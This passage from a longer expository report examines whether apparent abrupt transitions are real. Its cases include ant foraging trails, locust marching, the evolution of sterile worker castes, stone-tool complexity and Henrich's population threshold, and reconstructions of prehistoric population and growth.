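These imaginary colonies are much smaller than the real ones, but they show why the change is abrupt. A colony of 45 can't keep a trail, while a colony of 50 can keep 26 ants on one. The colony of 50 also has two stable states, so its trail grows if 15 ants happen to find it but fades if only 5 do.

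Beekman and her co-authors looked for these two states in real colonies. To give a colony a head start, they put the feeder next to the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it to 50 cm from the nest. Colonies of 300 ants did not benefit. In colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by an average of 4.6 with the head start and 2.6 without it, give or take 3.3 in both cases. That fits a first-order transition with hysteresis, but the difference is small compared with the variation. Myers adds that some nests may have had a larger share of foragers than others, which could also explain why colonies of the same size behaved differently.

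The box stayed the same size, so larger colonies were also denser, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and density. Calvert and colleagues argue that the number of parts alone sets many such thresholds, and they distinguish these from phase transitions, which usually depend on how strongly the parts interact. They compare these thresholds to that of a cluster of water molecules below freezing, which needs about 90 molecules to sustain ice.

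Larger groups of animals are not always more ordered. Calvert and colleagues cite experiments in which schools of fish lost their common direction as they grew, although the fish stayed about equally close together. They also compare three models of ants choosing between two identical food sources. In one, small colonies concentrate on a single source at a time and large colonies use both. The other two predict the opposite, and Calvert and colleagues know of no experiment that has settled the matter. So even where theorists agree that a threshold exists, they may disagree about how the group behaves on either side of it.

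### Marching locusts

Young desert locusts, which cannot fly, march across the ground in bands. In 2006, Buhl and six co-authors put different numbers of them in a ring-shaped arena and used tracking software to record which way each one walked. Myers describes three patterns. At low density, the locusts had no lasting common direction. At intermediate density, they marched together but sometimes all turned round. At high density, they kept to one direction until the trial ended. These patterns matched a one-dimensional version of the Vicsek model, and the experiment became prominent evidence that real animals undergo a density-driven transition.

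Iain Couzin, who worked on the earlier study, later helped to overturn this result. In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (2025), Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues point out that dense groups also tend to be well ordered, so the earlier work could not show whether a locust responds to density or to order. To separate the two, they placed a real locust, free to walk in any direction, among virtual ones. They varied the virtual band's density from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and its order from random directions to perfect alignment. In 421 trials, the real locust followed well-ordered bands more closely, even sparse ones, and density had no significant effect.

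To test whether locusts copy their neighbours' direction, they then placed a locust midway between two virtual bands marching in parallel. A Vicsek particle would march alongside the bands, but most of the locusts walked sideways towards one or the other. In the field in Kenya, locusts without a sense of smell rejoined a marching band and kept to its direction, whereas blinded locusts wandered at random even in dense bands. The locusts therefore rely on sight, and they seem to use it to pursue other locusts rather than to match their heading.

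Sayin and colleagues also reanalysed the 2006 data. Small groups tend to look more aligned than large ones even if the animals ignore one another. If four locusts each choose a direction round the ring at random, all four agree one time in eight, while twenty locusts all agree about once in 500,000 times. After allowing for such effects, they found that alignment did not depend on density in the old experiment either. Couzin told Wright, "Things we thought we saw weren't there" (*Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules*, 2025).

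The new work removes the evidence for a density-driven transition in desert locusts and contradicts the rule that was supposed to cause it. The case against a critical density for band formation depends on the reanalysis. In the virtual-reality trials, the experimenters set how ordered each band was, so the trials show only how a locust reacts to an existing band.

Many of the other findings still hold. Locusts do march in ordered bands, and Sayin and colleagues can reproduce this with a model in which each animal reacts only to where the others are. The transition in the Vicsek model is still a correct result about that model. The physicist Alexandre Solon told Wright that the model predicts the start of collective motion in many systems, and that nobody would expect it to describe a locust between two swarms. The ant experiment is also unaffected, because an ant trail depends on where the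 ants go, not on whether they face the same way.

The locusts did show one abrupt switch, but it was in the behavior of a single animal. A locust following two virtual locusts that walked side by side kept to the middle while they were close together, but followed just one of them once they were more than a critical distance apart. Sayin and colleagues had predicted this from a model of how the brain settles on a direction.

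### How colonies with sterile workers evolved

Honey bees, ants and termites are eusocial, meaning that generations overlap, colony members raise the young together, and only some members reproduce. In the most specialised species, the workers never mate. Biologists call such a colony a superorganism because its workers support the queen's reproduction much as a body's other cells support its eggs and sperm.

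A worker that leaves no offspring can still pass on its genes through relatives. *Multicellularity in animals* explains why the mother's mating habits matter. If she mates with only one male for life, her offspring are on average as closely related to one another as to their own young (a relatedness of 0.5). A daughter then passes on as many copies of her genes by raising a sibling as by raising an offspring, so any advantage of working in a group favours staying. If the mother mates equally with two males, average relatedness among siblings falls to 0.375, and the daughter must raise four siblings to make up for three lost offspring. Colonies with lifelong sterile workers evolved only where mothers mated with a single male. Honey bee queens now mate with many males, but their ancestors did not when sterile workers first appeared.

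*Molecular patterns and processes in evolving sociality* describes the biologist Andrew Bourke's scheme for how societies evolve, in which a group first forms, then persists, and finally becomes a society whose members can't live alone. A species can stay at an early stage, as many bees have.

How often eusociality evolved depends on how strictly one defines it. Under the strict definition, which requires workers that are sterile for life, *Multicellularity in animals* names four groups: ants, termites, vespine wasps (hornets and their relatives), and the corbiculate bees, which include honey bees and bumble bees. Looser definitions add several other bees, some thrips and aphids, and certain shrimps and mole rats. Halictine sweat bees alone account for three origins.

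The dates are far apart. Termites became eusocial about 150 million years ago, roughly 50 million years before ants and bees, according to *Hemimetabolous genomes reveal molecular basis of termite eusociality*. *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* gives much later dates for other groups and compares how often sociality was lost:

| Group | Age of its social life | Losses |
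|---|---|---|
| Ants, termites, vespid wasps, corbiculate bees | more than 65 million years | none |
| Halictine bees | 20 to 22 million years | up to 12 |
| Gall-forming thrips | less than 10 million years | some species lost their soldiers |

### The point of no return

The biologist E. O. Wilson suggested in the early 1970s that highly social insects eventually pass a "point of no return", when they have acquired so many adaptations to colony life that their descendants can't go back to living alone. The table fits this idea, since the old groups never reverted and the young ones often did.

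However, a long history of social living does not make it irreversible. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* (Rehan, Leys and Schwarz, 2012) traces carpenter bees and their relatives to a common ancestor that already lived in small groups around 100 million years ago. At least four lineages have since returned to solitary nesting. The ancestral groups had no distinct worker caste, and true workers evolved only twice in this subfamily. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) places the irreversible step at the evolution of true workers. Once workers are physically committed to their role from an early age, a colony can't dissolve into independent breeders.

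Bumble bees complicate this account. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* reports that their workers, which still have the organ in which queens store sperm, can mate and start colonies of their own. The worker caste arose 25 to 40 million years ago, so such a caste can exist for a very long time without its members losing the ability to reproduce. This is not evidence of a return to solitary life, because the workers' offspring form a colony again.

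The claim that major transitions are irreversible can also be circular. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* attributes to Boomsma a framework in which separate organisms begin a major transition into a larger one only when their commitment becomes irreversible. By that definition, no major transition can reverse, and species that returned to solitary life never made one. The evidence for a one-way change is the record of ants, termites and the other old groups, in which biologists have found no reversal in more than 65 million years.

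### Switches and one-way changes

A foraging trail can form in minutes. A colony just above the threshold should lose its trail if it loses a few hundred ants, and regain it once enough new workers hatch. The colony could repeat this many times without any change in its genes or body plan. The evolution of a sterile worker caste, by contrast, affects every later generation and may have taken millions of years.

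Clonal raider ants usually hunt in small raiding parties, but Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment in which the ants switched to mass raids, like those of army ants, when researchers enlarged their colonies. Army ants may therefore have acquired mass raids mainly because their colonies grew over evolutionary time, while individual ants behaved much as before. In that case, each colony would have switched at a sharp size threshold, but the species could have changed gradually as large colonies became more common.

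Extrapolating from past transitions to a future one requires one-way changes, because each transition must have a date and leave behind a new state from which the next one starts. A trail that comes and goes has no such date. Sterile worker castes do last, but they have no single date of origin either, since termites, ants and sweat bees became social tens of millions of years apart while most insects remained solitary. A date such as 150 million years ago also doesn't show whether the change was abrupt. The laboratory evidence for sharp thresholds comes from the reversible switches, so it doesn't show that the lasting changes were sudden.

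## Early tools and the start of cumulative culture

Stone tools last almost indefinitely, so archaeologists can trace changes in human toolmaking more closely than biologists can trace the evolution of insect colonies. Several writers on long-run history identify a burst of art and invention about 45,000 years ago as an abrupt break in this record. Whether it was a break depends on what came before it and on how skills build up over generations.

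### Three million years of stone tools

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya. Their makers were probably not yet members of our genus, *Homo*. Most of the dates below come from a review by Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*.

| Tools | Oldest evidence | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Lomekwi 3 | 3.3 million years ago | Large, sharp flakes struck on purpose |
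| Oldowan | 2.9 million years ago | Flakes struck from a hand-held stone, the core |
| Acheulean | 1.75 million years ago | Hand axes and cleavers, often worked on both faces |
| Prepared cores | 900,000 years ago in an early form, widespread from about 300,000 | Cores shaped in advance, so that one blow removes a flake of predictable form |
| Upper Palaeolithic | about 45,000 years ago in western Eurasia | Many long, narrow blades, along with bone tools, ornaments and art |

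Each date is that of the oldest find so far, so the invention itself may be older. Key estimates from the dates of known sites that deliberate flaking began about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before Lomekwi 3. Old techniques also persisted after new ones appeared. In *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011), the archaeologist John Shea notes that people in rural parts of eastern Africa still strike simple flakes from pebbles.

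Toolmaking also seems to have continued without a break once it was established. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the gaps between dated Oldowan sites in Africa and found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill and later reinvented it.

### Skills that nobody could invent alone

Many animals learn from one another, but culture becomes cumulative when each generation adds to what it has learned, until people depend on skills no individual could work out in a lifetime. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bentley and O'Brien, 2012) describes this as a ratchet, because improvements stay in the population until someone adds to them.

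According to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), for example, making a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America, took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and small errors greatly affected how well the arrow worked.

*Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that toolmakers could have discovered the earliest methods for making sharp stone flakes without learning them from anyone. Stone tools alone are therefore not evidence of cumulative culture.

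To find out when toolmaking went beyond individual invention, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make different tools. Their sample covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. For comparison, they used tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people in experiments, and by striking stone at random. These took one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). The archaeological ranges, which combine its figures with those in ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*, were:

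| Period | Steps per tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, well before *Homo sapiens* appeared. They report that tool complexity increased rapidly only after that date. But the last row covers a very long time, and some of its most elaborate tools are recent. For example, a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19 steps, according to Scientific American. The ranges therefore show that toolmakers eventually far exceeded the baseline, but they don't show whether this happened in a single leap.

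Cumulative culture could also have begun earlier. People might have improved their tools over many generations while keeping them simple enough for a beginner to make, or they might have made their most complicated things from wood, which rarely survives.

### Klein's revolution

The archaeologist Richard Klein argues for a much later and more sudden change. Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002) describes his view that modern behaviour arose in East Africa about 45,000 years ago. Other versions of the theory put the change closer to 50,000 years ago.

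Klein's evidence comes partly from caves on the southern coast of South Africa. The people who camped there between 120,000 and 60,000 years ago had brains as large as ours. But they did not fish, rarely made bone tools or hunted dangerous prey such as buffalo, and left no undisputed art. People who used the same caves from about 20,000 years ago did all these things.

He also compares two migrations. Africans who moved into the Middle East about 100,000 years ago retreated when the climate cooled. Those who reached Europe between 40,000 and 35,000 years ago stayed, and the Neanderthals died out within a few thousand years.

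Since brain size had not changed, Klein proposed that a mutation had reorganised the brain and perhaps made modern speech possible. He admitted that nobody could test this directly, because fossils don't preserve the details of brain structure. But he said that numerous modern artefacts from Africa, indisputably much older than 45,000 years, would refute the idea. One candidate was a variant of FOXP2, a gene involved in language, but Shea reports that geneticists later found the same variant in Neanderthals.

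Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that the supposed package of modern behaviours developed piece by piece in Africa over a much longer period. Stibbard-Hawkes lists many early finds in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*. People were using ochre, a mineral pigment, in Kenya 295,000 years ago, and 164,000 years ago they may have been heating stone to make it easier to work. Pierced shell beads date from 142,000 years ago in North Africa, 120,000 in the Levant and 70,000 to 80,000 in southern Africa.

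Klein had answers to the finds known in 2002. Bone harpoons from a 90,000-year-old site in Congo showed less wear than the animal bones around them, so they might have come from a younger layer. He dismissed other early pieces as "a few isolated 'masterpieces'". Beads from three regions are harder to dismiss as isolated. In 2017 he still held that indisputable art and ornaments appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, so the disagreement is now partly about which finds meet that standard.

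The apparent break is also partly due to where archaeologists first looked. Shea explains that they defined the Palaeolithic periods in Europe, where Neanderthals and other earlier humans had made the older tools and *Homo sapiens* made the Upper Palaeolithic ones. Because one population replaced another there, the record would look abrupt even if the newcomers had developed their skills slowly elsewhere. Shea also compared stone-working methods from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago in eastern Africa, which has the longest continuous record of our species. He found wide variation throughout, with neither a revolution nor a steady accumulation of new methods.

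Poor preservation makes the lack of early art less informative. Stibbard-Hawkes studied near-complete records of the belongings of three present-day African forager groups. These foragers have minds as modern as anyone else's, yet they would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. An archaeologist who applied Klein's standard to their abandoned camps could easily conclude that they lacked modern minds.

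*Farewell to Behavioural Modernity* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) draws on a 2023 review by Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will, who question whether "behavioural modernity" is a useful concept. Some techniques, such as preparing cores and fixing stone points to handles, spread early and widely across Africa, but many later inventions appeared in one region, lasted a few thousand years and vanished. At one southern African site, ostrich-egg flasks and a distinctive way of heating stone lasted from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago.

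These disappearances count against Klein's mutation hypothesis, since people who had inherited a better brain should not have lost it every few thousand years. They don't fit a slow, steady climb either.

### Cutting edges in Jordan

Knudson's news article in Discover magazine, *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology*, presents new evidence that the change was gradual. The underlying study, *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (Nature Communications, 2024), has a narrower result. Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues measured more than 5,000 stone tools from five rock shelters in southern Jordan and calculated how many millimetres of cutting edge the toolmakers got from a gram of stone in each period.

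This ratio was lowest in the two earliest Upper Palaeolithic collections, whereas a revolution in efficiency at the start of the period should have raised it. It rose in the next phase, when toolmakers began to produce many small, thin bladelets, and that rise was larger than any later one. The ratio therefore increased in a large step rather than gradually, but the step came after the conventional start of the Upper Palaeolithic.

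Kadowaki and colleagues conclude that different parts of the culture changed at different times. They also warn against treating the ratio of cutting edge to mass as a measure of progress, because a large, heavy blade has little edge per gram but its owner can resharpen it many times.

Other evidence from the region does show a break at about the expected time. *The three waves* (2023), which analyses 17,809 stone pieces from Ksar Akil in Lebanon, reports an abrupt change in technique followed by gradual development. Whether a break appears therefore depends on the site and on what the researchers measure.

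### Henrich's threshold

Henrich's model explains how a population can gain or lose skills without any change in its members' brains. Suppose N people learn a skill, such as making nets, by trying to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that expert, but a few end up better, through luck or a successful experiment.

In the model, α is the typical loss of skill in copying and β measures how much the learners' results vary. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. Its peak lies α below the expert's skill, but the long tail pulls the average up by ε·β, where ε is about 0.577. The best of N learners is, on average, β·ln(N) above the group's average, and the next generation copies that person. The average skill, z, therefore changes in each generation by

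Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N).

Skill accumulates only if Δz is above zero, which requires more than a critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − ε).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If α is seven times β, the exponent is about 6.42 and the critical number is 616. For skills that are easier or harder to copy, the change per generation, in units of β, is:

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 6) | Middling skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
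|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +0.28 | −0.72 | −1.72 |
| 1,000 | +1.48 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +2.87 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| Critical number | 227 | 616 | 1,674 |

Like Eigen's error threshold for replicating molecules, this threshold marks the point where selection of the best copies no longer makes up for copying errors. The number of learners is the control parameter, and the rate at which skill changes varies smoothly as that number passes the critical value. With a ratio of 7, a pool of 600 learners loses about 0.03β of skill per generation and a pool of 650 gains about 0.05β. Archaeologists would be unlikely to notice so small a change. Above the threshold, a population of constant size adds the same amount of skill in each generation, so the model doesn't produce exponential growth by itself.

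Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Allowing for children, older people and the division of work between men and women, he estimated that the pool of learners for a given skill was about 800 people. The Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. One Tasmanian site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago, after which bone tools disappeared.

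Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly over the same period. The model can account for both trends. In the table, the harder skill improves with 4,000 learners but declines with 1,000, while the easier skills still improve with 1,000, only more slowly.

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model to many groups spread across a landscape. Their simulated learners first copied a parent and could then copy someone more skilled. The skill level a region could maintain depended on how densely the groups lived and how often people moved between them.

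Genetic estimates of past population suggested that sub-Saharan Africa, when modern behaviour first appeared there some 90,000 years ago, was about as densely populated as Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic. On this account, modern behaviour appeared when a region became dense enough, without needing a mutation, and could vanish if the population thinned out.

### Objections to the threshold

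Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both models in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents and do not all seek out the best expert. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or copied the most common behaviour, larger populations did not become more skilled.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already dealt with this. If learners copy the expert a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

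Δz = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)].

Skill changes more slowly, but the critical number stays the same unless p is zero. The paper cites evidence that people in small societies often learn from their parents first and later from anyone who does better. For instance, Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters.

This reply is largely convincing, although the formula assumes that copying a parent loses no skill on average. If it loses as much as copying the expert does, the learners who copy the expert must be numerous enough to make progress by themselves. There would still be a threshold, but with p at one half it would be about 1,200 learners instead of 616.

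Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people can respond to a loss of skill in ways the model leaves out. If net-makers become less skilled and the daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90, the group may practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch rather than give up nets. They also argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easier to make than the baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters Tasmanians made afterwards. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

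The population estimates behind the 2009 paper are also in doubt. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates suggesting that African populations were shrinking when modern behaviour appeared there and that the European Upper Palaeolithic began when the population was unusually small. Klein had similarly objected that most African populations seem to have declined during a long drought between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago.

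Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies of living and recent societies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity. Two supported a link with population size, including one based on ten groups in Oceania. The other six did not, and four of those found that complexity was related only to environmental risk.

Henrich and colleagues respond that most of the negative studies used census figures, whereas N in the model is the number of people who share information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours can belong to a very large pool of learners. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. Some of these experiments reproduced the loss of skill in small groups.

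The original theory distinguishes the total population from the pool of learners, so this is a fair defence. But the distinction also weakens the theory's best-known application, because genetic estimates of past population don't measure who learned from whom, and nobody can count the learning networks of 90,000 years ago. The experiments support the mechanism, but the claim that it determined when modern behaviour appeared remains largely untested.

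Population size may not have been the only cause. Fogarty (2017) finds that a large population whose members have low cognitive capacity accumulates fewer cultural traits than earlier models predicted. Evidence for a population threshold would therefore not rule out a change in the brain as well.

### Hanson's example

The economist Robin Hanson sees history as periods of steady exponential growth separated by sudden jumps. In his blog post *Growth Mode Jump Example*, he took the 2009 paper as a concrete model of how one growth regime can trigger the next. Under the old regime, the population grows slowly. Once people live densely enough, groups gain more skill by copying one another than they lose through copying errors, and technology starts to accumulate.

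Hanson noticed a problem with the example. People could now improve their technology faster, but their population did not clearly grow faster until farming began about 10,000 years ago. That was some 35,000 years after the start of the Upper Palaeolithic and 80,000 years after the early African finds. A new growth regime should bring faster growth, and there is no clear sign of it at either date.

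A gradual record would be consistent with the threshold model. In the model, each skill has its own critical population size, so a slowly growing population would become able to maintain one skill after another, and a shrinking population would lose the hardest ones first. Regions would cross these thresholds at different times, and some would cross back. This pattern resembles the African record, but it gives no single date at which humanity entered a new regime.

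Bentley and O'Brien's series of three "tipping points" has the same difficulty. The Upper Palaeolithic is the second, after the origin of language and before the rise of machines that process information. They define a tipping point as irreversible, but people in Africa had started and stopped making art and ornaments several times before storing information in them became a permanent practice.

Hanson's example therefore still illustrates how slow growth could set off a new process, but it does not date a jump in growth. He asked whether farming needed an even higher population density or a minimum stock of earlier techniques. If it needed the techniques, skills that accumulated slowly, tens of thousands of years before population growth sped up, could have helped make that faster growth possible.

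## Farming and industry

Farming and industry are the two transitions that analysts have tried to measure as changes in growth. For example, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted doubling times for world product of about 224,000 years under hunting, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. These figures suggest two very large jumps in the growth rate, but they depend on estimates of population and output for periods thousands of years before anyone recorded either.

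### Where the world figures come from

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became widespread only in the nineteenth. In a few places historians can estimate earlier populations. For England, Wrigley and Schofield started from the 1841 census and used estimates of births, deaths and migration to work out the population of each year back to 1541.

Most of the world has no such records before 1500. For those centuries economists usually rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Richard Jones and Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examined how Jones and McEvedy arrived at their numbers. For Burma they cited a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they gave populations back to 400 BCE. They often seem to have picked a round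 growth rate and worked backwards, and they gave 35 percent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Elsewhere they guessed how many people a given kind of economy could feed. They wrote that they had "not often" just pulled figures out of the sky.

They put world population in 1 CE at 170 million, partly because a low figure fitted the exponential curve they thought population had followed. A curve fitted to their series will therefore partly reproduce that assumption.

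For dates before 10,000 BCE, many series use three figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE comes from multiplying an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres. The alternatives are no more reliable. For example, Roodman found that the area and density stated for a rival estimate of half a million people multiply to 9.65 million.

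The various series mostly agree, but their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six of them and describes the method behind all six as educated guesswork. The economist Michael Kremer combined Deevey's figures with those of McEvedy and Jones in 1993, and his estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to derive from a single source, according to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

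Estimating world product also requires an assumption about income. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per head in detail from 1820 onwards and more roughly for a few earlier dates, starting with 1 CE. In the OECD's *The World Economy*, he explains that his first pre-1820 figures were rough totals, meant mainly to emphasise how sharply growth accelerated after that year.

For earlier periods, analysts usually assume that people lived close to subsistence. Roodman sets annual income at $400 per person for 10,000 BCE and earlier, so a population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE gives a world product of $1.6 billion. As long as income per person stays constant, output grows exactly as fast as population and therefore provides no separate evidence of a break.

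De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, preferred to estimate early incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, world income per head was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of yearly population growth, and he assumed that this relationship had always held. He also printed a version with constant income per head before 1500. The two versions use the same population figures, but between 1300 and 1500 world product grows by 83 percent in the first and by 18 percent in the second.

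De Long reprinted the work in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), where he wrote that economists who lack data can make it up "out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth to low incomes. He also had some physical evidence of poverty, since men in farming societies before industry averaged about 160 cm in height, compared with 175 cm before farming. The difference supports the claim that farmers had low incomes, but it casts doubt on the idea that income stayed constant when people took up farming. If the taller foragers were also better off, farming raised output by less than it raised population.

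### How three guesses can make a break

The U.S. Census Bureau has collected published estimates of world population. They range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE, from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for 1 CE. An analyst who joins three such figures with steady growth can get very different histories:

| Millions of people in 10,000 BCE, 5000 BCE and 1 CE | Yearly growth before 5000 BCE | Yearly growth after 5000 BCE |
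|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 170 | 0.004% | 0.071% |
| 1, 20, 400 | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| 4, 40, 170 | 0.046% | 0.029% |

The first row is the series that Kremer and De Long use, and its growth rate rises about sixteenfold in 5000 BCE. The second combines figures from the edges of the published ranges, and that jump disappears. The third replaces Kremer's figure for 5000 BCE with Blaxter's estimate, which De Long describes as about eight times higher than anyone else's. With that estimate, growth slows just as farming spreads.

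Interpolation can also hide a real change. Roodman fills gaps in the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per head therefore falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although he notes that average income in Europe is thought to have risen after the Black Death.

Population estimates for recent centuries are good enough to show that growth accelerated. Among the estimates the Census Bureau lists, the combination that shows the least acceleration has population growing by 0.08 percent a year from 1 CE to 1700 and by 0.41 percent a year from 1700 to 1900, so the growth rate rose at least fivefold. This comparison doesn't work for farming, where the evidence has to come from individual regions.

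### Population growth among the first farmers

Domesticating a crop usually took thousands of years, and so did the shift from living mainly on wild food to living mainly on crops, according to *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, a paper on northern China. This makes it hard to say when any increase in population growth should have begun.

In eastern North America, the population grew before people domesticated plants about 5,000 years ago. Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel reconstructed the region's population from more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates. It nearly doubled around 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, according to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016). This growth may have pushed people into farming.

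Elsewhere the growth came with farming or soon after it. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* reports that the growth rate on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after the first rice farming. According to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, the population of the central Mediterranean began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago, and then declined for a thousand years.

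Cemeteries provide another kind of evidence, because a growing population contains many children and the young therefore make up a larger share of its dead. Archaeologists compare the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 with the number aged 5 or over. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) found that both cemeteries and radiocarbon dates pointed to faster growth after farming reached Europe. Researchers have detected similar signs in the Americas, the Levant, and East and Southeast Asia, according to *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios*.

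### Foragers and farmers compared

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, measured population growth over thousands of years and came to a different conclusion. Larger populations leave more datable material, so they used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of population, after correcting for the loss of older remains. They analysed 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and compared the result with a published growth rate for Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm.

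Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foragers' population grew by 0.041 ± 0.003 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. The European farmers' population grew at about the same rate. An earlier estimate for North America as a whole was 0.05 ± 0.03 percent a year, or a doubling about every 1,400 years, with a range of about 870 to 3,500 years.

Early farming populations could have boomed and still grown no faster than foragers in the long run. If a farming population doubled in 300 years and then stayed level for 1,400, it would average 0.04 percent growth a year over the whole period. Forager populations also had large swings. In Wyoming and Colorado, they sometimes grew or shrank for a century at a time at more than ten times the long-run average rate.

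Zahid and colleagues also show that a small, lasting increase in births would have doubled population growth. At the death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, an average of 4.11 births per woman would sustain growth of 0.04 percent a year, and 4.15 would sustain 0.08 percent. Some researchers think that farming added about two births per woman. If death rates had stayed the same, population would have grown by about 1.6 percent a year, and after 1,100 years a village of 1,000 people would have had more descendants than there are people alive today. Deaths must therefore soon have risen nearly as much as births.

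The comparison sets foragers on one continent against farmers on another, whereas the ideal test would follow the same population before and after it took up farming. Zahid and colleagues also cite a growth rate calculated from estimates of world population, which they call a completely independent check. Those estimates come from Klein Goldewijk, whose historical database draws on McEvedy and Jones. McEvedy and Jones assumed steady growth, so the agreement adds little evidence.

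De Long's 2014 reprint gives a faster rate of population growth for farming times, 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, which doubles the population about every 1,000 years. This rate depends on a guess that 5 million people were alive in 5000 BCE. If there were 20 million, the rate would be about 0.046 percent, close to the foragers' rate.

Of the four possible meanings of "phase transition", the appearance of a new kind of organisation fits farming best. People who had lived mainly on wild food came to depend on stored crops, usually in permanent settlements, though this took thousands of years and happened at different times in different regions. Some regions also had a discontinuity in population, but forager populations also rose and fell, which makes it less clear how unusual these booms were. The evidence does not establish a permanent increase in the growth rate.

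*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* attributes rapid expansions to the feedback between population and technology. Such a feedback can create a critical threshold, but a boom in the radiocarbon record doesn't establish that there was one, because the boom could also have other causes, such as a change in climate.

### When growth began in England

In the traditional account of the Industrial Revolution, the British economy took off suddenly around 1800. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, describe how later work challenged this account. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution, which implied that Britain was already richer in the mid-eighteenth century than economists had thought. For example, if output per head was 100 in 1830, growth of 1 percent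 a year would put it at 55 in 1770, while growth of half a percent would put it at 74, which means more of the growth must have come before 1770.

In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors published estimates of British output per person back to 1270, which show slow but steady growth from the start. The date when growth began depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | When growth began |
|---|---|
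| Real wages in England | about 1800 |
| Urbanisation in Western Europe compared with other regions | about 1500 |
| British output per person | by 1270, when the series starts |
| World population | hundreds of thousands of years ago |
| English productivity | about 1600 |

The last row is Bouscasse and colleagues' own result. Productivity is the amount that an economy produces from given quantities of land, labour and equipment. They inferred it from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. Their simplest model is

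W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α,
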